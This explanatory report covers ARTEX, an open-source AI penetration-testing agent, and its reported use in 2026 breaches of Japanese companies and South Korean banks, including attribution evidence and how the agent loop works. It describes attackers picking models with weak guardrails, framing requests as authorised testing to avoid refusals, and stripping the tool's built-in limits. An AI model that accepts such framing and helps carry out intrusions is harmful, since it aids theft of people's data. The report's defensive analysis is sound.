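# The AI hacking tool ARTEX and the 2026 cyberattacks on Japan and South Korea

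## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On 19 October 2026 the Japanese security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (GMO Ierae) reported that a server attacking Japanese companies was running ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to look for ways into computer systems. The firm published the finding in a blog post titled *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (roughly, "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions").

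The Japanese finding drew much of its attention because of its timing. Japanese companies had been announcing leaks of customer data for months. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reported more than 600 corporate cyber incidents in Japan by early October, already above the total for all of 2025. Twelve days before the Japanese finding, the US security firm CrowdStrike had tied the same tool to data thefts at South Korean financial institutions in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). News agencies linked the two findings. A story by the Spanish agency EFE, published in Paraguay by ABC Color as *Los ciberataques en Japón y Corea del Sur emplearon la misma IA* (2026), said in its headline that the attacks in both countries had used the same Chinese AI.

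The finding is narrower than the title of the post. It concerns one server that ran ARTEX and targeted about 20 Japanese companies, and six other servers on which GMO Ierae found AI in use but did not name the tool. Eight of the companies that the firm identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October. The 600 incidents are a much larger and more mixed group, which includes ransomware attacks, in which an intruder locks a company's computers and demands payment. GMO Ierae's evidence covers only a few of the 600 incidents.

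A headline about "GMO and the cyberattacks" may concern either of two companies. GMO Ierae is the security firm that investigated the attacks. Its parent, GMO Internet Group, is a technology conglomerate listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and it was also a victim. A conference pamphlet by GMO Internet Group (2026) places Fukumori, the author of the 19 October post, at GMO Ierae and lists the parent's executives separately. *GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」へのサイバー攻撃でハッカーが犯行声明* (Mimura, 2026) reports that in October an attacker broke into one of the parent's cloud services, Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, and demanded a million dollars. The group's head, Kumagai, said that in-house hackers had warned of the problem beforehand, *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ* (Okada, 2026) reports.

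### The order of events

- Summer 2026: The number of Japanese organisations announcing data leaks begins to rise. By early October specialists from three security firms are calling the situation abnormal, according to Inoue (2026), in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*.
- Late September: An intruder starts breaking into South Korean financial institutions and continues into early October. Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank are among the institutions with breaches.
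- 6 October: Mimura (2026), in *韓国で相次ぐ 金融機関へのサイバー攻撃*, reports that related attack addresses have turned up at seven Korean financial firms, and that there are traces of ARTEX on the infrastructure behind the attack on Shinhan Bank. Whether the attacker used AI is still an open question at this point.
- 7 October: CrowdStrike publishes its report on the Korean attacks. In Seoul it is already 8 October, the date on much of the news coverage.
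- 14 October: GMO Ierae publishes a first post on the Japanese attacks. From forensic logs, the records that investigators recover from breached systems, it infers that AI was probably at work. (Some coverage dates this post to 15 October.)
- 19 October: GMO Ierae reports that it has found ARTEX itself on a server attacking Japanese companies.
- 26 October: Japan's National Cybersecurity Office publishes a paper on data leaks from cyberattacks. Such leaks have risen sharply in 2026, and so has the number involving a million records or more, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).
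- 15 November: The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) carries the results of an investigation by JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents. Working with overseas security firms, the centre has found about 1,000 suspect servers online since October.

The first entry counts announcements, and a company may announce a breach long after the intruder got in. Toshio Nawa, a visiting researcher at Japan's Institute of Information Security, said in a 6 October interview for ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) that some of the autumn's reports concerned older intrusions that investigators had only just uncovered. Others, he said, were updates from companies that had since learned how much they had lost. A single breach at a shared supplier can also produce many announcements. Sim and Teo give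 the example of an intrusion at one IT vendor, Scala Communications, which exposed 220,000 records at Daiwa Securities and another 100,000 at Citizen Watch. So the rise in disclosures is real, but it is weak evidence that attacks jumped in September, and even weaker evidence that a new tool caused the jump.

### The tool and the terms that describe it

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find weaknesses so that they can be fixed. The system's owner usually limits what the testers may touch and receives a list of the weaknesses they find. Criminals follow many of the same technical steps, but without permission and in order to exploit the weaknesses, so a tool for testers can also serve attackers. Umebayashi (2026), in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*, describes ARTEX as a penetration testing tool. It is also open source, meaning that its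 code is public and anyone can copy, run or change it.

ARTEX relies on a language model for its reasoning. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. Given a question, it produces an answer, and given an error message from a website with a request for advice, it may produce a sensible guess at what went wrong and what to try next. A language model only produces text, so on its own it cannot open a web page or log in anywhere.

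An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next, with little human direction. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, carries out the action it chooses, and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, abandons it or hits a limit. Older automated scanners also send large numbers of requests to websites, but they mostly work through a fixed list of checks. An agent can change its plan after an unexpected reply, which previously required a person.

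An agent's model backend is the language model it calls to make decisions. The operator can swap the backend without changing the rest of the program. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker in the Korean case relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For some of the work, the attacker also used GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the US company xAI, through sessions of Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent program for coding, but users can connect it to other companies' models, so traces of it on a server do not show which company's model produced the answers. GMO Ierae did not name the models used in the Japanese attacks.

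An attack server is a computer from which someone runs attacks. The security firms' reports usually call it "attack infrastructure", a phrase that can cover one machine or several. It may be a physical machine or a virtual one, which is a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate machine. Attackers have good reason to use an attack server because the victim's logs then record its address instead of the address of the attacker's own computer. Investigators can sometimes learn more from the server than from the logs, which contain the requests that reached the victim's website. The server may still hold the tools that sent those requests, and sometimes the operator's notes and instructions. GMO Ierae based its first post on logs and its second on an examination of the attacking side.

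The reports repeatedly mention SQL injection, an old technique that tricks a website into passing an attacker's text to its database as a command. A site with an ordinary login form keeps its accounts in a database, which takes commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor enters a name and password, the site sends the database a command that amounts to "find the account with this name and this password". If the database finds one, the site lets the visitor in.

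A carelessly written site builds the command by pasting the visitor's typing straight into it. The database then can't tell the programmer's words from the visitor's. Instead of a name, an attacker can enter text that finishes the command early and adds a new ending. The altered command might ask for an account regardless of the password, in which case the database returns a match and the site logs the attacker in. With other wording, the same flaw can let an attacker copy the contents of the database, including customer records. The long-established remedy is for the site to send the command and the visitor's typing separately, so that the database treats the typing as data whatever it contains.

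Attempts of this sort occurred in the Japanese wave. Cyber Security Cloud, a Japanese web security company, traced what looked like a single attacker in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026). The attacker tried to get past a login by SQL injection, then logged in with their own account and probed for ways to take other users' loyalty points. A person could do all of this by hand, so judging whether an AI agent did it depends more on the pace and pattern of the activity than on the techniques used.

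### Tool, person, place and state

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Analysts usually rate their confidence in it as low, moderate or high, because the evidence is almost always indirect. CrowdStrike did not connect the Korean attacks to any group it already tracks, but it judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated".

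Many news reports simplified this. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) uses "Chinese hacker" in the headline but "Chinese-speaking hacker" in the summary. The headline of *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026) also gives the attacker a location. Such coverage extends the word "Chinese" from the software to the person, from the person to a place, and sometimes to a government. These are four separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

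The attacker's tool is the easiest thing to establish, because investigators can find a program on a server and identify it. They found ARTEX in both countries, but this identifies the tool used on particular servers, not across the whole wave of attacks. The security company Trend Micro titled its study of three attack bases aimed at Japan *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026).

ARTEX is open-source software that anyone can download, so its use reveals very little about who the attacker is. CrowdStrike based its view that the attacker speaks Chinese partly on the tool's Chinese origin and partly on instructions the attacker had written to the AI in Chinese, but that still leaves a very large number of candidates. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported on 8 October that Korean police were still examining whether an individual or an organised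 group was responsible.

CrowdStrike placed the attacker's main server in Hong Kong, but this does not show where the attacker was, since a server's operator can control it from another country. The suggestion that the attacker was in mainland China rests on personal details found in the attacker's AI sessions. Those details led to a suspect who, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), "may be" a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link.

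On 16 October, Harumichi Yuasa, dean of the Graduate School of Governance Studies at Meiji University, told Sim and Teo that there was "at present, no evidence suggesting direct nation-state involvement", and that the attackers wanted personal data to sell for quick profit. GMO Ierae's post three days later did not name a government or give the attackers' nationality or location. A person can live in a country, speak its language and use its software without working for its government. To show that a government was involved, investigators would need evidence of orders, payment or protection, or at least a close match with the known methods of a state's hackers.

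## ARTEX and how an AI agent attacks a website

### The developer and the release

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by the network company Cisco's security researchers, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) both give this date. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August, but July is better supported and fits the FBI's finding that attackers were already using the tool in August. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

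Autumn-27 writes in Chinese, and the original software has a Chinese interface. Greig identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, citing an article in The Wall Street Journal. The developer denies any part in the attacks, and writing a tool is not evidence of using it against anyone.

It is not clear which licence ARTEX carried. The FBI and Cisco Talos call it open source, but open-source licences differ on whether someone who alters the code must publish the changes. The uncertainty matters little to what happened next, because the common open-source licences let people keep and share the copies they already have, even if the developer later closes the project.

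On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its report on the Korean attacks, Autumn-27 took the code off GitHub and posted a statement. The developer said that ARTEX was made for "academic research purposes" and to help with authorised testing (Murata, 2026, *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは*), and that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Autumn-27 also announced that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates.

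The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. Murata reports that the South Korean security company AhnLab had found altered versions in circulation by 15 October, and that it concluded several operators were reusing, changing and redistributing the code. The FBI also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, though it is unclear who sells it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, still hosted copies in late November. In *I’m not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) asked several of the people distributing these copies about requests to take the tool down. It is unclear whether GitHub itself considered removing them.

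Researchers can estimate how widely ARTEX has spread because many operators leave its console, the web page from which they control the tool, open to the internet. AhnLab identified 600 public addresses running it in October, most of them in the United States, China, Hong Kong and Singapore. In early November the internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 exposed machines (*ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos*, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports 8,427 consoles in scans from 1 June to 24 November, 7,596 of them first seen after the developer removed the code. That total includes every console seen at any point in the period, so comparing it with Censys's count does not show how much use grew in November. Security researchers also run ARTEX, so not all the consoles belong to attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools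 leaked online* (2026) reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were in use alongside other malicious tools, which is a more cautious indicator of misuse.

### How the agent works

ARTEX is what engineers call a harness, a program that connects a language model to the tools it needs. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the chassis, body and wheels. The operator connects a model and enters a target, an objective and limits on what the tool may touch.

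ARTEX then divides the work between several agents. AhnLab's researchers identified three roles: one agent sorts out the objective, a planner decides on the next task, and a worker carries it out with ordinary security tools. The planner bases each new task on the result of the last one. According to Cisco Talos, the program also records the machines it has found, their weaknesses and its own progress in a shared graph, which links related items. A long job needs such a record because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The graph also makes a password found in one place available to an agent working elsewhere.

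To see one round of the cycle, suppose the target is a gift shop's website where customers can log in and look at their past orders.

1. The agent maps the target. It lists the shop's pages and forms and the software they run on, and finds the customer login, the order page and an old portal for suppliers.
2. The model proposes a weakness. Each order has a number, and the order page may display any order whose number appears in the request, without checking who is asking.
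3. The worker tests the idea. It logs in with an account of its own and asks for an order that belongs to someone else.
4. The site's reply goes back to the model, which has to work out what it means. The shop may have refused the request, returned an error or displayed a stranger's name and address.
5. The planner chooses the next step. After a refusal it may vary the request or turn to the supplier portal. After a success it may check whether the same flaw exposes every order.
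6. The program records the result, including failures, so that later rounds do not repeat them.

An older automatic scanner would run a fixed list of tests on the same shop, compare each reply with a stored pattern and report the matches. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat and works well for known flaws in widely used software. It works badly for the order page, because a page showing a stranger's order loads just as correctly as a page showing one's own. Recognising the flaw requires understanding that the order belongs to another customer. Scanners are also poor at combining their findings. One might report a password left in a page's code and a login form on the supplier portal, but a person would have to think of trying the password on that form.

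A language model can make both connections. In its second notice on the subject, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the bureau gives rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as typical behaviour of such programs. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term here for what other sources call AI. It does not mean that the programs outperform every human hacker.)

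This flexibility makes agents less reliable. A model may misread a reply and spend an hour on a flaw that does not exist, and two runs against the same site may go differently. Every round also needs at least one call to the model, which takes time and usually costs money. Agents therefore use scanners rather than replace them. Cisco Talos reports that frameworks of this type run free tools such as nmap, which finds the services a machine offers to the network, and nuclei, which checks for known flaws.

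AhnLab tested the cycle by running ARTEX in an isolated laboratory. The researchers gave it short instructions to break into a target and to attack nothing else. With no further help, it used the web server's file upload function to run commands on the server. The company concluded that the tool could go from first access to the internal network behind a site. This is good evidence that the cycle can run without a person, but the laboratory server had an exploitable upload form, and the result may not hold for a company whose staff watch its logs.

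Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Microsoft studied a group, which it considers aligned with the Chinese government, that had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that most of the group's targeting failed. In several cases, however, the group went from a first look at a target to privileged (administrator-level) access in less than three hours. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December notice.

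### The models in the Korean campaign

The main backend in the Korean campaign was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, Coker reports, citing CrowdStrike's findings. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, so one person or one small group was running two agent programs on at least three models from three companies.

DeepSeek Flash models dominated in the analyses of attacker-controlled ARTEX consoles that the FBI reviewed. The bureau says attackers favored them because they are capable enough, are relatively cheap, and show no observable guardrails when a request is presented as penetration testing. Guardrails are the refusals and filters that a company builds in to stop its model from helping with harmful work. Price matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because a single intrusion may take hundreds of calls to the model. ARTEX can also work with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's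 GPT models, so the operators used DeepSeek by choice.

How the attacker got access to DeepSeek has not been established. The attacker may have had an account with the company or gone through a reseller, a business that buys access to models and sells it on. The route affects what DeepSeek could have noticed. Requests from a direct account reach the company under one customer's name, but a reseller may pass on many customers' requests mixed together, in which case only the reseller knows who sent which.

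### Claude Code and Claude

Several reports describe Claude as central to the Korean case. Coker's article opens with the attacker using ARTEX alongside Anthropic's "Claude AI model", and The Korea Times describes questions that the attacker asked Claude. Neither description establishes which model the attacker used, because "Claude" may mean Anthropic's family of language models or the program Claude Code.

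Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and by default sends its requests to one of Anthropic's models. A user can switch to another company's model by changing the address it sends requests to. The program still saves its session histories and memory files under the same names, so to find out which model answered, an investigator needs the settings for that session, a model name in the session record, or the logs of the company that received the requests.

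In the Korean case, the attacker left session files in open folders on a server. The files contained questions about marketplaces for stolen Korean data and Telegram groups that trade in it, and a request for a security researcher's résumé. A Claude model may have answered all, some or none of these prompts. The news accounts do not identify which model answered each one, and "asked Claude" may mean only that the attacker typed into Claude Code.

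These questions, whichever model answered them, were about selling the data and finding a job. According to Coker, the attacker mainly used ARTEX for the break-ins. A server also held a file of instructions in Chinese for Claude Code on how to carry out penetration testing, which suggests that Claude Code was also one of the attacker's technical tools. However, the file is not evidence that a Claude model helped to break into a bank.

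It is unclear whether Anthropic, DeepSeek, Zhipu or xAI closed any of the attacker's accounts after CrowdStrike published its findings. One of the models the attacker used was GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Zhipu planned to use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay would have ended about a month before the Korean attacks began.

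### What publication gives defenders and attackers

Villager, an earlier AI penetration-testing tool, raised the same dual-use problem as ARTEX, because attackers can use it as readily as testers can. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September 2025 that it was available as an ordinary software package and linked to a company supposedly based in China. The AI security firm Straiker called Villager a "concerning evolution in AI-driven attack tooling".

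Publishing a tool like ARTEX can help defenders. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) notes that security teams use this kind of software to probe their own systems before attackers do. Tests by human specialists are expensive, and a small company may go years without one, while a free AI agent can test a website every time it changes. Researchers can also examine public code. AhnLab could run ARTEX in its laboratory and describe how the tool's agents divide the work, which helps other companies prepare for it. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that other researchers found security flaws in ARTEX itself.

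Attackers get the same speed and can benefit more from it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can aim the tool at hundreds of companies at once, while a company has to repair the flaws it finds in its own systems, which may mean rewriting old software without interrupting the business. The FBI notes that ARTEX does particularly well against neglected systems such as partner portals, sales-support tools and staff applications. Many of these are supporting systems, which lie outside a company's core system but may still hold customer data. They are the systems an owner is most likely to leave out of a test.

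The timing made this worse, because attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, before most companies had a realistic chance to try it on themselves. Meyers says in the ABC News article that the agents have not come up with new types of weakness and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". That is a fair point about technique, but it is less reassuring for a company with a long list of known but unrepaired flaws, which had been protected largely because no attacker had got round to them.

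Some specialists think that nobody should publish such tools. David Shipley of Beauceron Security, quoted in an article on longform.social, called it "irresponsible" to release software this sophisticated as open source. He was speaking of CyberStrikeAI, a similar program, but the argument applies equally to ARTEX. The usual reply is that attackers would use something else. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, another open-source agent, and lists other tools, so withdrawing one would not have left attackers without any. ARTEX may still have made a difference. Censys found about twice as many exposed copies of ARTEX, which is newer than PentAGI. This suggests that a convenient program attracts users whom the existing ones did not, though publicity may account for part of the gap.

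A middle course is to publish the tool with built-in limits, and ARTEX had some. *ARTEX AI Penetration Testing Framework Agent* (2026), a user guide sold by SouthStone Publications, describes rules that intercept certain actions, blacklists of systems that the agent must leave alone, and points at which a person has to approve the next step. These help an honest tester avoid damaging a client's system or straying into somebody else's, but they do little to stop a criminal. The operator sets the permitted scope and can enter the victim's address, and anyone with the source code can delete the restrictions. To have real control, a maker would have to keep the code private and run the tool as a service for customers whose identity it had checked. Autumn-27 moved to closed source only after copies had spread.

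Companies that provide models have more power over an attack in progress, because an agent using a hosted model has to send it a request in every round. The provider can train the model to refuse, watch for accounts whose requests together amount to an intrusion, and close them. But an authorised test and a crime may consist of identical requests, differing only in the owner's permission, which the model cannot verify. Attackers take advantage of this, and the FBI warns that their traffic may contain reassuring words such as "authorized". A provider could ask for proof of permission or restrict security work to customers it has vetted, but would then turn away some legitimate testers.

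Even a strict provider can stop only attackers who depend on its model. ARTEX lets the operator change backends, so an operator refused by one company may switch to another. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models and then using the stolen access to carry out more thefts, so an account that a provider closes may belong to another victim. None of these controls applies to a model whose weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account and the company that released it cannot take it back.

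## The South Korean bank breaches and how CrowdStrike traced them

### Shinhan Bank

The South Korean disclosures began with Shinhan Bank. According to *신한은행 고객 2만5천 명 대출 관련 개인정보 외부 유출* (Yoon, 2026), the bank confirmed on the afternoon of 30 September that an outsider had bypassed the identity check on some of its loan services. It announced the breach the next day. The attacker had taken data on about 25,000 customers, mainly names, phone numbers, annual incomes and the loan limits the bank had calculated for them. The data also included 66 resident registration numbers, South Korea's national identity numbers, and 97 items of "connecting information", a code that lets online services recognise the same person.

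The attacker got in through a page on Shinhan's mobile website where loan brokers, who find borrowers and submit applications to the bank for them, could check an application's progress. The Herald Economy's *대출모집인 전용 서비스 ‘보안 구멍’…신한은행 정보유출 원인* (2026) outlines the method. The attacker studied how the page exchanged data with the bank, bypassed the identity check, and then repeatedly requested records, randomly changing values such as customer numbers. Each number that worked led to more of that customer's data. Shinhan said the breach was unrelated to the app that its ordinary customers use for banking.

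Lee (2026), in *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers*, mentions a different explanation that circulated on the day of the announcement. The attacker was suspected of credential stuffing, which means trying login details stolen from one service on another. The Herald Economy's version fits the bank's own statement better, because an attacker who can skip the identity check does not need stolen passwords. But that version relies on unnamed sources in the financial industry, and the Financial Security Institute, which investigates such incidents for the industry, had not finished its investigation.

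### KB Kookmin, Hana and the other institutions

KB Kookmin Bank disclosed a breach on 2 October. The attacker had entered a mobile system that employees use for work, and the bank at first counted 119 affected customers. On 26 October it raised the total to 2,210 people, adding 1,631 customers and 460 current and former employees whose data had been exposed in the same attack. NewsTomato's *국민은행 해킹 정보유출 2210명으로 확대* (2026) reports that the bank and the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the financial regulator, found the additional victims during an inspection of the breach.

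KB's update also reported that more sensitive data had leaked, including account numbers, deposit balances, loan amounts, overdue card debts, credit ratings and encrypted resident registration numbers. The bank said that the items varied by customer and that about four had leaked for most people. The leaked employee data included staff numbers, contact details, branches, and dates of appointment and retirement.

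Twelve days before this update, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the government body in charge of financial policy, had said it knew of no leaked account numbers in any of the incidents (Do, 2026, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*). The FSC was describing what investigators had found so far, and readers can easily mistake such early assurances for a finding that the data is safe.

Hana Bank also disclosed on 2 October that it had lost the details of 89 customers through a sales-support system separate from its internet and mobile banking. The data included resident registration numbers, names, addresses, phone numbers and employers (Lim, 2026, *하나은행, 해킹 사고 89명 고객 개인정보 유출*). If the attacker obtained registration numbers for all 89 customers, this small breach exposed more of those numbers than Shinhan's did. Hana had learned on 1 October of hacking attempts against other financial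 institutions. It reported the matter to the FSS, then blocked the internet address involved and checked its similar systems.

The attacker took data on 11 outsourced developers at BNK Busan Bank, according to Seoul Shinmun's *하나·부산은행도 해킹 사고* (2026). Song's *신한·KB국민·하나은행 줄줄이 고객정보 뚫려… 해킹에 금융권 공포 확산* (2026) reports that two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attacks but lost no data.

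The attacks also reached smaller lenders. By 4 October, seven financial companies, including the consumer lender Hyundai Capital, had confirmed leaks, which together exposed the data of about 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records (Ye, 2026, *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출*). Coker notes that Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people. The Shinhan breach affected fewer people but got most of the headlines. If Yegaram was one of Ye's seven companies, it and Shinhan together account for nearly all of the 66,000.

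### Why these systems held customer data

The systems at Shinhan, KB and Hana were all supporting systems that held or could retrieve customer data because their users needed it. A broker checking whether a client's loan has gone through needs information from the client's file, which also contains the client's income and loan limit. Employees working from a phone may need a customer's balance or credit rating. They also need to contact colleagues, which probably explains why KB's system exposed staff records too. A salesperson opening an account for a customer has to enter the customer's identity details.

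These users also have to reach the systems from outside the bank's offices. Brokers are not bank employees and should not have access to its internal network, so Shinhan put their service on its public mobile website. Such a service relies on its own checks to control who can see each record, and at Shinhan those checks failed. The Herald Economy reported that one question for the investigation was whether the bank had adequate means of detecting the repeated requests.

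*신한은행 이어 KB국민은행도 뚫렸다* (Yoon, 2026) describes KB's staff system as an internal channel that had received relatively little security attention. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike made a similar point in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), saying that if the banks tested only their central systems and not those for employees, "then they left those systems exposed". He did not establish what any particular bank had tested.

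The regulators' plans also suggest that such systems were a weak point. In November the FSC ordered checks on all systems that outsiders can reach, including those for staff management, internal work and services for business partners. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (Do, 2026) lists the areas that the checks single out because recent breaches had mostly occurred there or because companies might have neglected them. These areas include login and access controls, test and temporary systems, and the interfaces through which sales and management programs request data.

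### How many institutions were affected

Published totals range from four banks to 37 companies. They come from different dates, and some include every institution an attacker tried to enter, while others include only those that lost something. The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) adds two large churches to the list of possible victims.

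| Date (2026) | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 4 banks, plus 2 | Four banks with leaks, and two that detected attacks but lost no data | Song |
| 4 October | 7 companies; 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records | Financial companies with confirmed leaks | Ye |
| 9 October | At least 9 banks | Banks that had disclosed an attack or that local media had reported as targets | Claims Journal |
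| 9 October | 9 banks and 2 churches | Institutions looking into attacks that may have involved AI | The Straits Times |
| 14 October | 16 companies; about 100,000 records | Affected financial companies of all kinds, as counted by the FSC | Do |
| 5 November | 37 companies; 40 incidents; about 473,000 records | Incidents that financial companies reported between 30 September and 3 November | Do |

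Reuters reported the figure of nine banks. That figure counts reported targets, so it may include banks such as Woori and NongHyup, where the attacks failed. The FSC's November total includes only four banks, which matches the four that had announced leaks by 2 October. The FSC lists savings banks separately, and Reuters may have counted some of those as banks. Stanciuc reports that the police investigation opened on 6 October covered seven financial firms, the same number Ye had given two days earlier. The FSC's totals exclude the churches because they are not financial companies.

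On 22 October Moon still gave the total as 16 companies, with the data of roughly 100,000 people exposed. The FSC had reported the same figures eight days earlier, but it had counted records. The number of people may differ, since one person may appear in several records and some records concern companies.

The number of companies known to have been attacked rose from 16 to 37 in three weeks, but some of the 21 additional companies may have been attacked earlier and only discovered it during that time. In mid-October the authorities were using the attackers' internet addresses to search for further victims, and they warned that the total might rise. The published totals do not separate older intrusions from new ones, so they do not show that attacks more than doubled.

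The later count also has a different mix of victims. The largest group is ten electronic payment and similar firms, and the count also includes five investment firms, five savings banks, three insurers and three cryptocurrency businesses. The four big banks had announced breaches affecting about 27,300 people in total, so most of the 473,000 records must have come from other companies, even allowing for the difference between people and records.

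Attackers stole money as well as data from a few small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lending platforms, taking about 1 billion won in total. The money came from accounts that pool customers' funds, such as "hot wallets", which hold cryptocurrency and stay connected to the internet. The FSC knew of no individual customers who had lost money and no leaked account passwords, but by this point it listed account numbers among the data that had often leaked.

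### CrowdStrike's evidence

CrowdStrike published its report on 7 October, a week after Shinhan discovered its breach. According to Coker, CrowdStrike's researchers linked all the attacks they studied to one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. The machine at that address was running ARTEX. It also had an open directory, a folder whose contents a web server displays to anyone who visits. People sometimes set one up to move files quickly and forget to restrict access. The open directory let the researchers see the attacker's files.

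The address behind the attacks also hosted ARTEX, a tool suited to carrying them out. Together, these findings are good evidence because each alone could have another explanation. An address that appears in several victims' logs may belong to a relay that many people use to hide their traffic, and a server running ARTEX may belong to a security researcher. Finding the tool on the server still doesn't show that it performed a particular break-in. The Korea Times is similarly cautious, describing the server as "likely used" against Korean financial institutions.

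The open directory held the file of Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code. It contained the address of another server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main infrastructure. *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* (Bang, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's explanation that the attacker used the Hong Kong machine for control and carried out the attacks from the separate server. With this arrangement, if a bank blocks the attacking machine or has it shut down, the operator keeps the files and can start again from somewhere else.

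The Hong Kong server's own open directories contained ARTEX configuration files, Claude Code session histories and Claude memory files, so both machines held traces of the same two programs. This makes the link between them much stronger than the address in the text file alone would, because the attacker could have copied that text from someone else. The shared traces support the view that one operation controlled both machines, but they don't show how many people took part, since colleagues can share a server and its files.

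Configuration files record how an operator has set up a program, such as which language model it should call. They are evidence of preparation, but a correctly configured tool may still fail to get into anything. Memory files contain notes that Claude Code keeps for use in later sessions. They can show what the operator was working on over several days, though the notes may contain the model's mistakes.

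Session histories are the most informative records because they preserve the user's requests and the program's work in order. CrowdStrike used them to reconstruct how the attacker worked. They also contained the questions about selling stolen Korean data, the clearest sign of a financial motive. But users can lie to an AI program, and a model's reports of success may be false. To confirm a theft, investigators need to match the session with a bank's logs or the stolen data.

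The known overlap between the attacker's activity and the victims consists mainly of two systems. CrowdStrike listed one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile work-support system for employees among the systems the attacker had compromised, and these descriptions match Shinhan and KB Kookmin. The match may not be fully independent, because CrowdStrike may have taken the descriptions partly from the banks' announcements. Both banks had described their breaches publicly before 7 October, and Coker writes that the attacker "reportedly" entered the two systems. The match is much stronger evidence if CrowdStrike found the descriptions in the attacker's files.

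CrowdStrike did not establish who the attacker was, how far the breaches extended or how much data was stolen, and it said the total number of affected organisations was unconfirmed. Meyers told Bang that the company's moderate confidence about the attacker's language and motive means a likelihood above 50 percent, though analysts avoid numbers because they can mislead. The rating does not apply to the finding that ARTEX was installed on a server, which the researchers could check directly.

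CrowdStrike sells security products, and Meyers told Bang he had come to South Korea to strengthen the company's position there. The company therefore has a commercial reason to publicise AI attacks, which makes confirmation by Korean investigators more valuable. The FSC had not confirmed CrowdStrike's account by 14 October. A week after the report, the authorities were still examining whether the incidents were connected, whether the same attacker was behind them and whether the attacker had used AI.

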